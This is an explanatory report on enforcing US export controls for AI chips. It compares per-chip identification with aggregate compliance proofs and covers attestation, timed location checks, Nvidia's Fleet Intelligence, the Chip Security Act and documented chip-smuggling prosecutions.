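# Does AI chip export enforcement need the identity of each chip, or only aggregate proofs of compliance?

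## What do AI chip export controls restrict, and what is per-chip or aggregate evidence?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale abroad of the most powerful chips for training and running AI models, chiefly to keep them from China. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips Sold to China* (2026) traces the policy partly to concern that such chips could strengthen the computing and military capabilities of US adversaries. These controls are most effective at the point of sale. Once the chips are abroad, some are diverted, meaning they go to a place, user or use that their export terms forbid.

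To detect or rule out diversion, a government needs evidence about chips beyond its reach. It can ask for per-chip evidence, which identifies every chip, or aggregate evidence, which shows that a group has the right number of chips or is in the right country without identifying any of them. The choice also affects companies that follow the rules, because a list of every chip in a data center reveals a good deal about the firm that runs it.

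### What the rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls, decides on license applications and investigates breaches. Its rules sort goods by Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and the servers that contain them under 4A090.

Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mostly on its total processing performance, or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

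TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second (multiply two numbers, add a third), and bit length is the size of the numbers. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry usually counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data center chip, performs roughly 1,000 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 2 × 1,000 × 8, or 16,000. The top category, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance density (roughly, TPP per square millimeter of chip) is 5.92 or more. A lower band covers weaker data center chips. Chips under 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt from both.

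Every chip of a given model has the same total processing performance (TPP), so an exporter can classify a crate of H100s without identifying the individual chips.

Whether a sale needs a license then depends on the destination and the buyer. Sales to some countries, about 45 according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), need one whoever the buyer is. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to this group when it took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS considers the risk of diversion in those five countries higher than normal, though it exempts buyers with a US headquarters or parent if the seller files reports. A sale anywhere in the world also needs a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, so a sale to a Chinese company's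 subsidiary in Frankfurt needs one. The November rule also covers data centers that rent out large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in those embargoed countries or owned by a parent there.

The controls apply to exports, to re-exports (from one foreign country to another) and to in-country transfers, in which a chip changes hands or purpose without crossing a border. They depend on the end user, the party that will actually have the chips and run them, rather than on the distributor. A controlled chip remains controlled when it is built into a foreign-made server, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) that the limit on rented computing can bind later holders of the chip, including those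 who took no part in the original sale.

Export licenses can carry conditions that call for different kinds of evidence. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China with case-by-case review. In the rule's text in the Federal Register (2026), one condition caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the volume sold for use in the United States, and another requires the recipient to screen out unauthorized remote users. BIS can check the cap by comparing two totals, but it can't use totals to find out who is logging in to a server.

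### Why control weakens after the sale

The legal duty still applies to a chip after delivery, but the seller can no longer see what happens to it. Exporters do most of their checking before delivery, when they look into who the customer is, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report for the think tank IAPS, rates such checks as a good screen against front companies but useless for monitoring a customer afterwards. On-site inspections work but take a lot of labor. Video tours are cheaper, but an operator can stage them or fake the footage with AI. Avellar also describes BIS as short of money and modern technology, a gap that even the $450 million requested for fiscal 2027 would not fully close.

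*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), a survey of proposed chip-based controls, argues that the export rules assume someone can check users and uses after the sale, spot diversion through third countries and stop restricted firms from getting equivalent computing elsewhere, but provide no means of doing so. This is a little harsh on BIS, which does inspect and prosecute, but the structural criticism is right, because a license's conditions must hold for years and the paperwork only records what was true on one day.

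The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips after the controls on China tightened. It attributes this mostly to Chinese firms renting computing there, which was apparently lawful at the time, with smuggling as a probable second cause. Import totals alone cannot distinguish between the two.

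### Keys, attestation and location

The oldest way to tell one chip from another is a serial number, printed on or stored in the chip or server. Serial numbers are easy to copy, and labels can be removed. *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* (Suri, 2026) mentions a smuggling case in which someone used a hair dryer to move serial-number labels. A serial number is also of little use without a sale list, the record of which chips went to which buyer. The chip designer, the server maker or a regulator may hold that list.

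A device key is much harder to copy. It is a secret number, unique to one chip, that never leaves the chip. The chip uses it to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that chip. The protection lasts as long as nobody extracts the key.

Attestation uses that signature to report facts about the chip, such as its model and firmware version, to a remote party. The remote party sends the chip a random number, and the chip includes it in the signed statement it returns. Because the number is new each time, a recording of an earlier reply will not be accepted.

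To verify a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a request and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that reaches a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds of the request comes from at most 500 kilometers away. Hong Kong is about 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a chip look farther away than it is, but it can't look nearer unless someone has extracted its key and put it in another device. Avellar notes that the method shows little about chips in transit or in a warehouse that nobody has plugged in yet.

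None of this has to work against the owner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) presents location checks partly as a cheap way for owners to show that they still have their chips. The paper draws on a 2024 workshop of hardware, machine learning and policy researchers.

### One operator, five kinds of evidence

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company runs data centers in Malaysia. It has bought 10,000 H100s under a license that requires the chips to stay in the country and in the company's possession. They fill 1,250 eight-chip servers across several sites and total about 160 million TPP. Malaysia also requires its own permits for moving US AI chips through or out of the country, as The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* reported. BIS asks the company to show that it is complying with the license. The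 company could send any of five kinds of evidence.

(a) It could send a list of all 10,000 serial numbers and the site of each chip. This is per-chip evidence, which identifies the individual chip it concerns. BIS can compare the list with the sale list to find chips that were sold to this operator but not reported, or reported but sold to a different buyer. An inspector can also visit a site and check the chips in a server against the list. However, BIS also learns how the company divides its computing power among its sites, which the company might prefer to keep from competitors and perhaps from a foreign government.

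(b) A list of scoped pseudonyms would hide more. Each chip combines its device key with a label for the reporting period, such as "first quarter 2027", to produce a code and a proof that a genuine chip made it. The same chip under the same label always produces the same code, so if BIS receives 10,000 different codes, it knows that 10,000 different chips produced them. If two operators claimed the same chip in that quarter, its code would appear twice. The codes change with the label each quarter, and BIS cannot link the new ones to the old. It also cannot match a code to the sale list. If only 9,900 codes arrived, BIS would know that 100 chips had failed to report, but not which ones.

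(c) The operator could instead have every chip send a property proof, which shows that an unnamed chip has a stated property, here that it is a genuine H100 in Malaysia. BIS receives 10,000 such proofs, but it can't use them to count chips unless something else rules out repeats, because one chip could have sent all 10,000. A property proof is enough for a customer who only wants to know that the chip it is renting is genuine and in a permitted country.

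(d) A proven total by country, here 10,000 chips in Malaysia and none anywhere else, reveals the least of the cryptographic answers. It is an aggregate compliance proof, meaning evidence about a group of chips that identifies none of them. The operator could back it with a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the total follows correctly from valid signed reports without revealing anything else. BIS would learn the total but nothing about sites or individual chips. How far BIS can rely on the total depends on whether the calculation counts each chip only once and whether the operator left any chips out.

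(e) Last, a director could sign a statement that the company complies. The statement contains no evidence about the chips themselves, but it gives BIS someone to pursue if the claim is false.

The answers get less detailed from (a) to (e), but that doesn't make them less reliable. If the operator types the serial numbers into a spreadsheet, a full list of 10,000 chips is no better supported than a director's statement, and it can still include a chip that left for Shenzhen last month. A total built from signed replies gives far less detail but is much harder to fake. Fair comparisons have to hold the strength of the evidence behind each answer constant, which arguments for and against chip identity often fail to do.

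### Whether a chip has an identity, who sees it, and when

People who argue about "identifying chips" may be disagreeing about any of three things, and it helps to keep them apart.

A chip's identity, if it has one, is set during manufacture. A serial number gives it a weak identity, and a device key gives it a strong one. Evidence can be anonymous even when the chips are not. The pseudonyms in (b) come directly from device keys, and a total that counts each chip once requires some way to tell chips apart during the count. Property proofs don't require individual identities, since a manufacturer could put the same key in a whole batch of chips. But anyone who extracted that key from one chip could then imitate all the others in the batch.

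In the example, the operator knows its chips' serial numbers, the designer or server maker may hold the sale list, and BIS and the Malaysian authorities see what the law entitles them to or the operator shares. An outsider can learn almost nothing from a serial number, but the holder of the sale list can use it to trace where the chip started. O'Gara and colleagues want safeguards on how third parties obtain and act on such information, because companies fear for their trade secrets and governments could use the same reports for surveillance.

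BIS might receive identities every month, only during an inspection, or only once it has grounds for suspicion. A sealed identity is recorded now, but nobody can read it until a stated condition is met, such as a court order. The Malaysian operator could send BIS a proven total each quarter, along with a sealed copy of the full list. BIS would then hold both aggregate and per-chip evidence, but could read only the aggregate evidence until the condition was met. So a choice between "per-chip" and "aggregate" may settle only what the regulator routinely reads.

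### What the evidence is for

Avellar stresses that verification only finds violations. Punishing them takes an investigation and, if that confirms the breach, enforcement action. The tasks involved need different evidence. A reliable count might be enough to detect that chips are missing. Tracing them means working out which chips they were and who has had them. Proving a violation means satisfying a court that a particular person broke the rules. Limiting use is a separate problem, since a chip can stay in its rack in Malaysia while a prohibited customer rents it from abroad.

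Verifying a treaty differs from enforcing export controls, where one government sets the terms and can pursue violators. Under a treaty that limited AI computing, rival states would have to convince each other that they were complying, and none would readily hand over a list of its own chips. Avellar expects methods developed for export control to carry over to such agreements. Ansari is more cautious, finding that the hardware mechanisms treaties would need most, such as on-chip metering of computation, are the least mature.

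## What identifies an AI chip today, and who must report it?

A recent AI chip has three identifiers: a serial number printed on a label, a serial number stored in memory that software can read, and a device key. Who must report them is less settled. The broadest requirement so far comes from a company, Nvidia, which announced on 30 November 2026 that specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States must use its monitoring software to verify the identity and location of their chips. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require some kind of check on exported AI chips. The bill would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip.

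### Labels, stored numbers and keys

A printed serial number identifies a chip without any software, even when the chip is still in its crate. But people can move the labels onto dummy machines, as prosecutors allege in a case over servers from the US company Super Micro. An inspector will then find serial numbers that match the sale list.

Reading the stored number is much faster. A server can list the serial numbers of its eight chips almost at once, so an operator can collect 10,000 of them without sending anyone to inspect the servers. But the numbers pass through an operating system that the operator controls, so an operator who has sold 500 chips to a smuggler can alter the software to keep reporting them. One script can fake any quantity of stored numbers, whereas moving labels takes someone with a tool at every server. For a regulator on another continent, the electronic list may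 therefore be the weaker evidence.

A chip with a device key produces its own signature, which the operator's software can't forge. The check can fail even if nobody extracts the key. A chip that is broken, switched off or in transit signs nothing, and a missing signature doesn't show whether the chip is in a repair shop or in Shenzhen. An operator can also forward a request over the internet to a chip that has left the country and return a valid signature.

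Tracing a chip to its buyer by its key requires sales records, just as tracing it by serial number does, and it may be that no single company has complete records. Nvidia may know which server maker received a chip, and the server maker may know which distributor bought the server, but neither necessarily knows who has the chip now.

### From the chip to Nvidia's root certificate

Anyone can generate a key, so a verifier needs a way to tell that a key belongs to a real Nvidia chip. The chip therefore carries a certificate, which is a signed statement that its public key belongs to that chip. The signature on the certificate leads back, usually through one or more intermediate certificates, to a root certificate that Nvidia controls. A verifier who trusts the root can trust the chip's key without having seen the chip.

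In a technical post of May 2026 Nvidia describes how its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, uses this chain:

1. Software on the server asks the chip for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The chip signs the measurements with a key that its certificate covers.
3. The software sends the signed evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS).
4. NRAS compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the chip's firmware.
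5. NRAS returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence.

Step 3 reveals the chip's identity, because the certificate is for a key that belongs to that chip alone. The pass or fail result in step 5 need only show that a genuine chip with approved firmware passed. Fleet Intelligence attaches this result to an entry in the operator's inventory, which makes it per-chip evidence. With the same hardware, a service could instead forward only the result to BIS. Nvidia would then know which chip had passed, while BIS would receive a property proof.

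BIS could check the signed evidence itself, if it received it, instead of relying on Nvidia's verdict. The check requires only the root certificate and the reference values, but BIS would then see the certificates too. Nvidia currently makes the chips, issues the certificates, runs the verifier and hosts the results, so relying on its verdict places a lot of trust in a company whose sales the controls restrict.

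### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia first described the service in December 2025 as an optional tool for data center operators who wanted to spot overheating and failing hardware early. The operator installs a program, the host agent, on each server that contains GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI). The agent only reads data and cannot change how a chip runs. It gathers:

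- the inventory of chips and the versions of their drivers and firmware;
- power draw, temperature and utilization;
- memory bandwidth and the health of the links between chips;
- error records, which help to predict failures.

All of this goes to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The operator can view it on a dashboard, for the whole fleet or by "compute zone", a group of servers at one site. The service checks integrity daily or on demand, and the operator can download reports that list the fleet with the results. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, and operators can write a sample of the agent's output to a local file to see what data it sends.

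Nvidia plainly built most of this for maintenance. An export inspector has no use for a chip's temperature, and Nvidia can learn something about the operator's business from how busy each chip is. An inspector cares about location, but that is the vaguest part of the public description. The May post explains how the service checks integrity but gives no method for locating a chip. The best account is a December 2025 Reuters story, *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, in which a company official said the software would use the time delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers and would be about as accurate as other internet-based services. That is probably accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not one Malaysian data center from another.

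Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. So the operator always sees the data, and Nvidia sees some of it. Nvidia has disclosed no automatic feed to BIS, which would see the results in an audit.

### The chips in the smuggling cases

Fleet Intelligence supports three generations of Nvidia's data center chips: Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200), Blackwell, and Vera Rubin, the newest. Attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For Hopper chips, the inventory relies on what the agent reads from the operator's own machine, without a signature from the chip.

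Known smuggling cases in which the chip model is identified usually involve Hopper chips or older ones. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) lists Justice Department cases that allege exports and attempted exports of $160 million in H100 and H200 chips, alongside $510 million in diverted servers. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced $13.4 million of Nvidia hardware through Southeast Asian routes between 2022 and 2025. The hardware consisted of H100s, A100s (the generation before Hopper) and GPUs from the AD102 series, which Nvidia designed mainly for gaming and workstation cards. The A100 and the AD102 are not on the list of supported chips.

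This comparison is somewhat unfair to Nvidia, because investigations lag the market by years. Smugglers may well be moving newer chips too. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs in the published weights of leading Chinese models that they were trained on Blackwell chips. Those chips could have been in a data center outside China, so the finding does not establish smuggling.

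The gap for Hopper also seems to be in Nvidia's service, not the chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a successful demonstration of timed location checks on H100s that relied on the chips' cryptographic attestation of their identity. Nvidia could presumably extend attestation to Hopper. That might do more to enforce export controls on the hundreds of thousands of H100s already abroad than any feature of next-generation chips.

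### The requirement of 30 November 2026

Fleet Intelligence could do little against smuggling while it was optional because, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, operators could decline to take part. Nvidia began to change this in early November 2026. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enroll in the service to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, which Nvidia can withhold from companies that don't enroll.

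The announcement of 30 November went further. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use the tool. The tool is meant to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there. One reseller with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that he would gladly promise to install the software if it helped his customers get approved for GPUs.

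Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. For comparison, Fernholz cites an estimate by the research organization Epoch AI that Malaysia alone imported 275,000 Nvidia AI accelerators in 2024 and 2025. The GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers are spread around the world, and the total doesn't show how many are Hopper chips that cannot attest.

Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or how it will verify location during an audit, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for operators who fail to comply. It is also unclear whether BIS auditors will get a list of chips or only a confirmation that everything matches.

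The larger limitation is that the requirement binds only neoclouds. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that smuggling usually runs through a shell company or distributor that imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them on. A shell company that never rents out computing is not a neocloud, and its chips may never run anywhere the agent is installed. The requirement can still make it harder for a real data center operator to lose chips unnoticed, if somebody follows up when a chip stops reporting.

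### Why timed location checks use identity

If the chip did not sign its reply, a cheap computer in a Kuala Lumpur office could answer a timed request on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. In Grunewald's description of the method, the reply to a landmark server (a trusted server at a known place) also includes the chip's authenticated identity.

A signature showing only that some genuine H100 had replied would be enough to defeat the decoy computer, so the decoy alone would not justify identifying each chip. But the server could not use such a signature, which is only a property proof, to count chips. The server also needs to know where each chip should be. A reply from Malaysia is fine if the chip's license names Malaysia but a problem if the chip should be in Norway, and the server can distinguish these cases only by linking the chip to the sale list.

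Designers use the device key for all of this because it is already in the chip. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already embedded in the processors. A scoped pseudonym could also prevent repeats, but it would lose the link to the sale list. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* instead recommends combining timed checks with a central registry of chips, so that regulators can more easily verify that none is in a restricted place.

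Some designs rely less on a central list, though their machines would still have to recognize each other. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly confirm to one another that they are still close together. A smuggler would have to move the whole group at once to avoid detection. An outsider would learn that the group was intact but not where it was, so a buyer who shipped an entire data center to China would pass the check.

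### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored a House companion bill with members of both parties. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the original bill required location verification within 180 days and then a study of further security mechanisms. Exporters would have had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use.

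The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, quotes the main clauses and compares them with the original. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, would add the act to the House defense bill with further changes.

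| | May 2025 | March 2026 (House committee) | June 2026 (defense bill amendment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism within | 180 days | one year | one year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | mandatory, within 180 days | mandatory, within one year | Commerce may require them |
| Study of stronger mechanisms due within | one year | two years | two years |
| Commerce's duty after the study | must require those it finds appropriate | may require them | may require them |

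The later texts replace a location requirement with a choice. Commerce must see to it that each exported product has a "chip security mechanism", and the June text lists four kinds:

(a) periodic audits or inventories on site;

(b) periodic attestations that all the products "are accounted for";

(c) timed location checks through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;

(d) any other mechanism that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that a product has not gone to a destination of concern.

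In (b), "attestation" means a declaration by a company, not a chip's signed statement. The company must have its headquarters in the United States, be a subsidiary of such a company, or be one that Commerce judges reliable. A US company or its subsidiary must also certify that it keeps continuous, secure control over the chips, including their repair and disposal. So a US cloud company with a data center in Malaysia could satisfy the act by declaring every quarter that nothing is missing, without sending anyone a serial number. The Malaysian-owned operator from the earlier example could do this only if Commerce judged it reliable.

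The mechanism only has to make it possible to verify reliably whether a product has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or another that Commerce names. A chip moved from Malaysia to Thailand in breach of its license would not count unless Commerce had named Thailand. In effect, the act requires a way to verify that each product is not in China or a similar place, but it does not specify the method.

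Under the March text, BIS would receive reports only when a mechanism still could not confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a product had not been diverted, or when there was evidence of tampering. The June text changes "includes a reporting requirement" to "may include" one, and would require Commerce to consult the public on who would have to file the reports and how. The designer, the server maker, the exporter or the operator could be required to file.

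No clause requires a record of each chip, but one permits it. Commerce may "maintain a record" of covered products with the location and current end user of each, and may require information for it from anyone who takes part in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting them. This record might still not list individual chips, because the act's definition of a covered product includes whole computers as well as integrated circuits, and Commerce could decide to track servers. The clause does not call for device keys. Rehman thinks the record should be mandatory, for enforcement now and for verifying a treaty later. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost, does not seem to have expected a large registry. CBO (2026) estimated that the extra work at BIS would take 10 employees and $12 million over 2026 to 2031. The tasks it lists are writing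 rules, processing licenses, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports.

Under the June text, the act also must not be read as an order to require kill switches, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a set area) or physical hardware changes for location checks. This suits existing chips, which already have keys. A failed check would therefore lead to an investigation without switching anything off.

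Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the act and two related chip bills on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Eastland reported in Bloomberg the next day that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed to go into the final defense package. Her sources said that negotiators had made minimal changes and expected to release the text within days. Congress still has to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century. If the president signs it in December with the June deadlines intact, Commerce must report to Congress on possible mechanisms by about July 2027 and issue a final rule by December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until late 2030.

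Senator Warren, who supports the act, has described the idea as tagging every chip that leaves the country "so we can tell what country it goes to". This describes option (c) fairly but option (b) poorly. The June text lets requirements vary by region and by company, so how much chip identification the law requires will depend on which option Commerce picks and for which countries.

### What the options cost

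Commerce may favor timed checks because of their cost. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that they were the cheapest option, according to the news site Infobae, citing an article in *MIT Technology Review*. According to the same article, they are also harder to evade than inspections and company declarations.

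Other cost evidence makes that ranking plausible. An audit needs people on site, so a second one costs about as much as the first. A timed check needs a software update and some servers, after which each additional chip costs almost nothing to check. IAPS estimated that setting up such a system and maintaining it for several years would cost under $1 million. Transformer, also citing IAPS, gives a higher figure for a worldwide network, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 each. The real figure could be lower, because the H100 demonstration used servers that Google already rents out. Even $12.5 million a year is small next to the $160 million of chips in the cases on the Senate committee's list.

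A company's declaration can cost more than a network of servers, even though a director can sign one in a minute, because the act's version requires continuous control over operation, repair and disposal. That control would be expensive for a company that doesn't already have it.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements untested and potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course do it, but Infobae reports that they never put this in writing. The November announcement weakens the association's objection, at least for the newer chips.

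### Registries and licenses for single chips

Proposals for a full registry are older than the act. Before the 2024 election, the research group Convergence Analysis proposed that chip makers register each high-end AI chip with BIS and that owners report every transfer. It thought registration would be easy to enforce because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market, so the government would need cooperation from only two or three companies. Transfer reporting would be harder because US law had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between themselves. Convergence Analysis thought this would require drastically expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to foreign-made goods that depend on US technology, and it expected allies to object. It also doubted that BIS had the money, and it dismissed security features on the chips as hard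 to build and easy to bypass.

That last judgment is out of date, since Nvidia's current chips can already attest. The point about transfers holds up better. Registration at the factory gives a regulator only the start of each chip's history, and diversion happens later, between parties with strong reasons not to report it. A signed reply from the chip could supply the missing registry entry without relying on anyone's honesty, so timed checks and a registry are more useful together.

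Foster wants to go further. He told *MIT Technology Review* that he will introduce a bill in 2027 to require licenses for operating advanced processors, with each processor verifying its license before it comes online. A license that any chip could use would be worthless once someone copied it, so each license would probably have to be tied to one chip's key. The issuer would then hold something close to the registry that the Chip Security Act leaves optional. A diverted chip would also stop working when its license ran out, whereas the Chip Security Act would at most reveal the diversion.

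## How have diverted AI chips been discovered and traced?

Investigators in the public smuggling cases worked mostly from export filings, bank transfers, messages and people willing to talk. As far as the public record shows, no case began with a serial number or a signed reply from a chip. Serial numbers are prominent only in the Super Micro case, where the alleged smugglers used them to deceive inspectors.

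This is weaker evidence against chip identity than it looks. Hardly anyone was checking exported chips individually while these schemes ran, so the schemes reveal little about whether such checks work. We can still ask whether an honest count of the buyer's chips, or a location check on each chip, would have exposed each loss sooner. The answer depends largely on whether anyone ever plugged the chips in where they were supposed to be. Most of what follows is allegation, and a guilty plea covers only that defendant's own conduct.

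### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of a network that bought Nvidia chips in the United States and sent them to China under false descriptions. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors traced over $50 million of the scheme's money to China. Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, charged separately, have pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

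Hao Global showed warning signs from the start. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that the company sat idle for a decade, then began buying AI chips from a North Carolina supplier in October 2024 while operating from a vacant office suite with a fake address. Hsu, who later pleaded guilty, acknowledged in writing that the chips had to stay in the United States unless he had a license. He then labeled the first batch "Computer Servers" and shipped it to Hong Kong through Singapore. On 24 February 2025, Commerce Department agents stopped 32 chips in Atlanta. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth had reached China.

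The best account of the detective work is *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS special agent's affidavit supporting the charge against Yuan. On 10 May 2025 agents interviewed a representative of a US logistics company, who told them about 14 pallets in a New Jersey warehouse and 26 more on the way. The customer, a logistics firm in China, had given only the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets, without the usual description of the contents. It kept sending "engineers" to open the boxes, and the representative had photographed what was inside. Two days later an undercover agent watched two of these engineers cover Nvidia's labels with labels for "SANDKYAN", a brand that appears not to exist. One engineer told the agent, in Mandarin, that this was for "export purposes".

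Agents also searched the Automated Export System, where exporters declare shipments to the government, for the shipping company due to receive the pallets. Since March 2025 the company had declared "adapter groups" and similar goods bound for an air freight facility near Toronto's airport, leaving the ECCN blank. A bill of lading for one such shipment named a Hong Kong logistics company as the final recipient. The supposed US exporter's address was a co-working space in Colorado, where nobody had heard of it. The agents could therefore connect a warehouse in New York to Hong Kong without identifying individual chips.

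Much of the other evidence came from the buyers. When agents took the New Jersey pallets away, the buyers thought the undercover agent had stolen them and offered him $1 million to return them, but insisted on an inspection before paying. Six inspectors arrived with an inventory that included 91 H200 baseboards (circuit boards that each carry eight chips), the same number that BIS later detained. Fox quotes at length from the group chat in which Yuan and others allegedly arranged the inspection. After the seizure, one member told the others to dissolve the chat and delete everyone.

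Agents approached an employee of Yuan's company, who agreed to help and reported a second batch of 85 A100s stored in the company's Virginia office. Agents followed the batch to a New Jersey warehouse, where it was labeled as "contactor controllers" and its papers listed a customer in Germany. A few days later, the papers listed a customer in Taiwan instead. BIS detained the shipment before its flight and opened all 26 boxes.

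The new labels on the boxes had fresh serial numbers and QR codes, and because of the altered labels BIS could not determine the part or model of 23 baseboards. The only papers in the warehouse that showed where any of the goods came from were one invoice and two bills of lading, the latter pulled from discarded packaging. Serial numbers stored inside the chips would have survived relabeling, and with a complete sale list they would have led to the original buyers. Agents may well have traced the chips this way later, since an affidavit of this kind needs to show only probable cause. On the published facts, though, per-chip evidence would have helped most in identifying and tracing these relabeled goods.

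After the seizure, the alleged conspirators circulated a document listing weaknesses in the cover story they were preparing. They feared that BIS would see through the Colorado shell company or obtain a Singapore firm's records from the SWIFT banking system, and they still had to invent contracts and invoices for sales that never took place. The version of the document in the affidavit contains nothing about serial numbers.

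An aggregate proof would have had little to check, because on paper Hsu's chips never left the country. There was no foreign operator to report a total and no license with conditions to verify. A per-chip check could have helped only if somebody had been watching for chips that failed to reply. If every chip had been required to sign a reply within 60 days of delivery, Hsu's first batch, which left for Singapore on 25 November 2024, would have been overdue by late January 2025, a month before agents stopped the 32 chips in Atlanta. No such rule exists for chips sold within the United States, and the Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms only for exported chips.

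### A Florida realtor and a California reseller

In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people, Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen, with exporting Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The Justice Department alleges that they bought the chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in a real estate transaction. Raymond allegedly supplied chips through his own electronics company in Alabama. Prosecutors describe four exports and say the first two took 400 A100s to China. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, which summarizes the court papers, reports that the other two involved H200 chips and HP supercomputers. It also mentions wire transfers from China to Raymond and other sellers, falsified contracts and false shipping documents.

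EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), a survey of federal prosecutions, mentions guilty pleas, judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence across the five cases, but still presents the Florida account as prosecutors' allegations. It is unclear what first drew attention to the four defendants. A realtor buying hundreds of data center chips is unusual, and a seller could have stopped the first order by asking what the company did. Knowing each chip's identity would have added little at that stage. Later checks could not have relied on Nvidia's monitoring software, which does not support the older A100.

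Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles, allegedly worked on a larger scale. Agents arrested him on 1 October 2026, and the Justice Department announced a three-count indictment in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). He has not been convicted. Prosecutors say he bought servers for supposed customers in Malaysia and Singapore, to which exports needed no license at the time, and had freight companies send them on to China.

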